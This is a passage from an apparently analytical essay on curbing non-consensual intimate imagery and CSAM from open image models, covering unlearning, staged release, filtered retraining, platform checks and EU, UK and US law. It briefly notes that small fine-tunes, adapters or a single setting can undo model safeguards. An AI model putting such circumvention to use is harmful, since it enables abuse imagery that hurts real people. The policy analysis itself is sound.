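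Developers who didn't filter their training data can try to remove an ability afterwards, which is called unlearning. This is much cheaper than retraining, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. According to Kamachee and colleagues, a newer method for image models resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on adult material, and the models could still learn from harmless pictures. A developer can find out whether unlearning will hold in its own model only by attacking the model in the same way before release. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported doing so.

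Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them. The developer can first offer the model as a service, perhaps with fine-tuning, watch what people try to do with it, and publish the weights later. Giving the weights to selected outsiders is much riskier, since LLaMA and Stable Diffusion both leaked at that stage. Running a service costs money, so Kamachee and colleagues warn that a rule requiring staged release would burden academics and small companies more.

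To raise adoption, a developer could fine-tune an old model into a safer one that still works with people's existing adapters. But adapters made for pornography would also work on it, and might restore whatever the developer had removed. Full compatibility could therefore attract users while losing most of the safety benefit.

A better approach may be to train a new model on filtered data and remake only the popular harmless adapters for it. Each adapter takes about an hour to train on a gaming computer, so a thousand would take around 1,000 hours. Training the first Stable Diffusion took some 150,000 hours on much faster processors. No major developer appears to have tried this approach.

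Tool defaults take little effort to set and reach almost everyone, but people turn off the ones they dislike. Defaults therefore work better for file formats and licence labels than for limits on what people can make.

Platforms can act on a model's purpose, which the developer of a general base model can't know in advance. They still have many models to check. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words often associated with NCII and CSAM and found more than 29,000 models. The words included "realistic" and "girl", so many of these models may be harmless, but a platform could check them far more easily than an outsider.

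### European duties for general-purpose models

The law influences these choices, and it treats base models, derivatives and platforms very differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market is its provider and must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

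Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably too small to qualify. If the processors averaged 10¹⁴ operations a second, 150,000 hours of training comes to

150,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²²

or about half the threshold. The image model with the longest record of misuse may therefore fall outside these rules altogether.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. Further training of a whole model takes computing roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. A fine-tune on 50 million tokens uses a hundred-thousandth of that, and merging models takes almost no computing.

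If nobody knows how much computing the original took, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the limit is a third of 10²⁵. Almost none of the derivatives on Hugging Face would reach either limit.

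Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk or if they make money from it in certain ways. PPC Land gives the example of a licence that is free for some users but requires payment for commercial use. Black Forest Labs licenses the main version of FLUX.1 this way, so the exemption probably doesn't cover that version.

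Most of these duties concern information rather than safeguards. Only providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce the risks. The public summary of training data could still help, because many popular models now come without one.

### The European ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

A separate European rule addresses harmful output directly by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make CSAM. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

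Under the legal text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also applies if the system has another purpose, but people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without "significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

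The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of such measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. It also makes what a provider should do after people get round the safeguards depend partly on how the provider distributes the system, including open-source release. A developer can't recall released copies, but could presumably fix the next version.

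For an open model, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Changing one setting to turn off Stable Diffusion's filter surely isn't one, so such a filter would not be enough. Training a new model on thousands of pictures probably is. Downloading someone else's adapter lies in between, since it takes a minute but changes the weights the model runs with. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

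It is also unclear how far the ban applies to model weights released on their own. The ban covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like an interface. An app that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but a file of weights on Hugging Face may not be. EDRi (2026), an association of digital-rights groups, complained that legislators had rushed the ban through by the wrong procedure, and these gaps lend the complaint some support.

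The ban may not cover hobbyists either. The Act's rules on putting products on the market apply to commercial activity, even where the product is free, so they may not cover someone who uploads an adapter for fun. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke (2026), a user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law has to deal with hobbyists.

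### British and American law

The United Kingdom has gone further on purpose-built models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The Act explicitly includes programs, electronic information and services, so it should cover an adapter trained for this purpose even if nobody runs it. It would not normally cover a general base model, because the developer made it for something else.

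A platform that hosts such a model commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. That gives platforms a reason to respond quickly to reports, but less reason to search for these models themselves. The offence was not yet in force in the version of the Act published in August 2026.

The same Act creates offences for tools that make intimate images of adults and requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026). An earlier law, from 2025, covers users. It made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or ask someone else to create one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*.

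American federal law concentrates on the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't require anyone to remove a model that generated such images. Arkansas went further with Act 827 of 2025, which lets its attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues cite it as a law aimed at models themselves.

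The table compares the main rules:

| Rule | Base models | Derivatives | Hosting platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, above 10²³ operations | Only after very large modifications | No |
| EU ban on systems that make NCII or CSAM | Unclear for bare weights | Yes, if sold or offered commercially as a system for this purpose | Not merely for hosting |
| UK offence on CSAM generators | Not if made for general use | Yes, if made or adapted for this purpose | Yes, if they know and don't remove promptly |
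| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | Must remove images, but not models |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Yes, without reasonable safeguards | Probably | Unclear |

Most of these rules place the duty on whoever builds or spreads something for a harmful purpose. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' advice to act against specially made models. But such models are easy to make when the base model already has the ability, and only the European ban and the Arkansas law put much pressure on the base model's developer to remove that ability.

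Under the European ban, one developer's caution can also make other developers' models safer, an effect the harm sum leaves out. Under the ban's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. If a developer shows that it can filter pornography from its training data without making the model worse, rivals who sell in Europe will find it harder to defend doing less. Its example could then lower the harm rate of their models, including those used by people who never tried its own.
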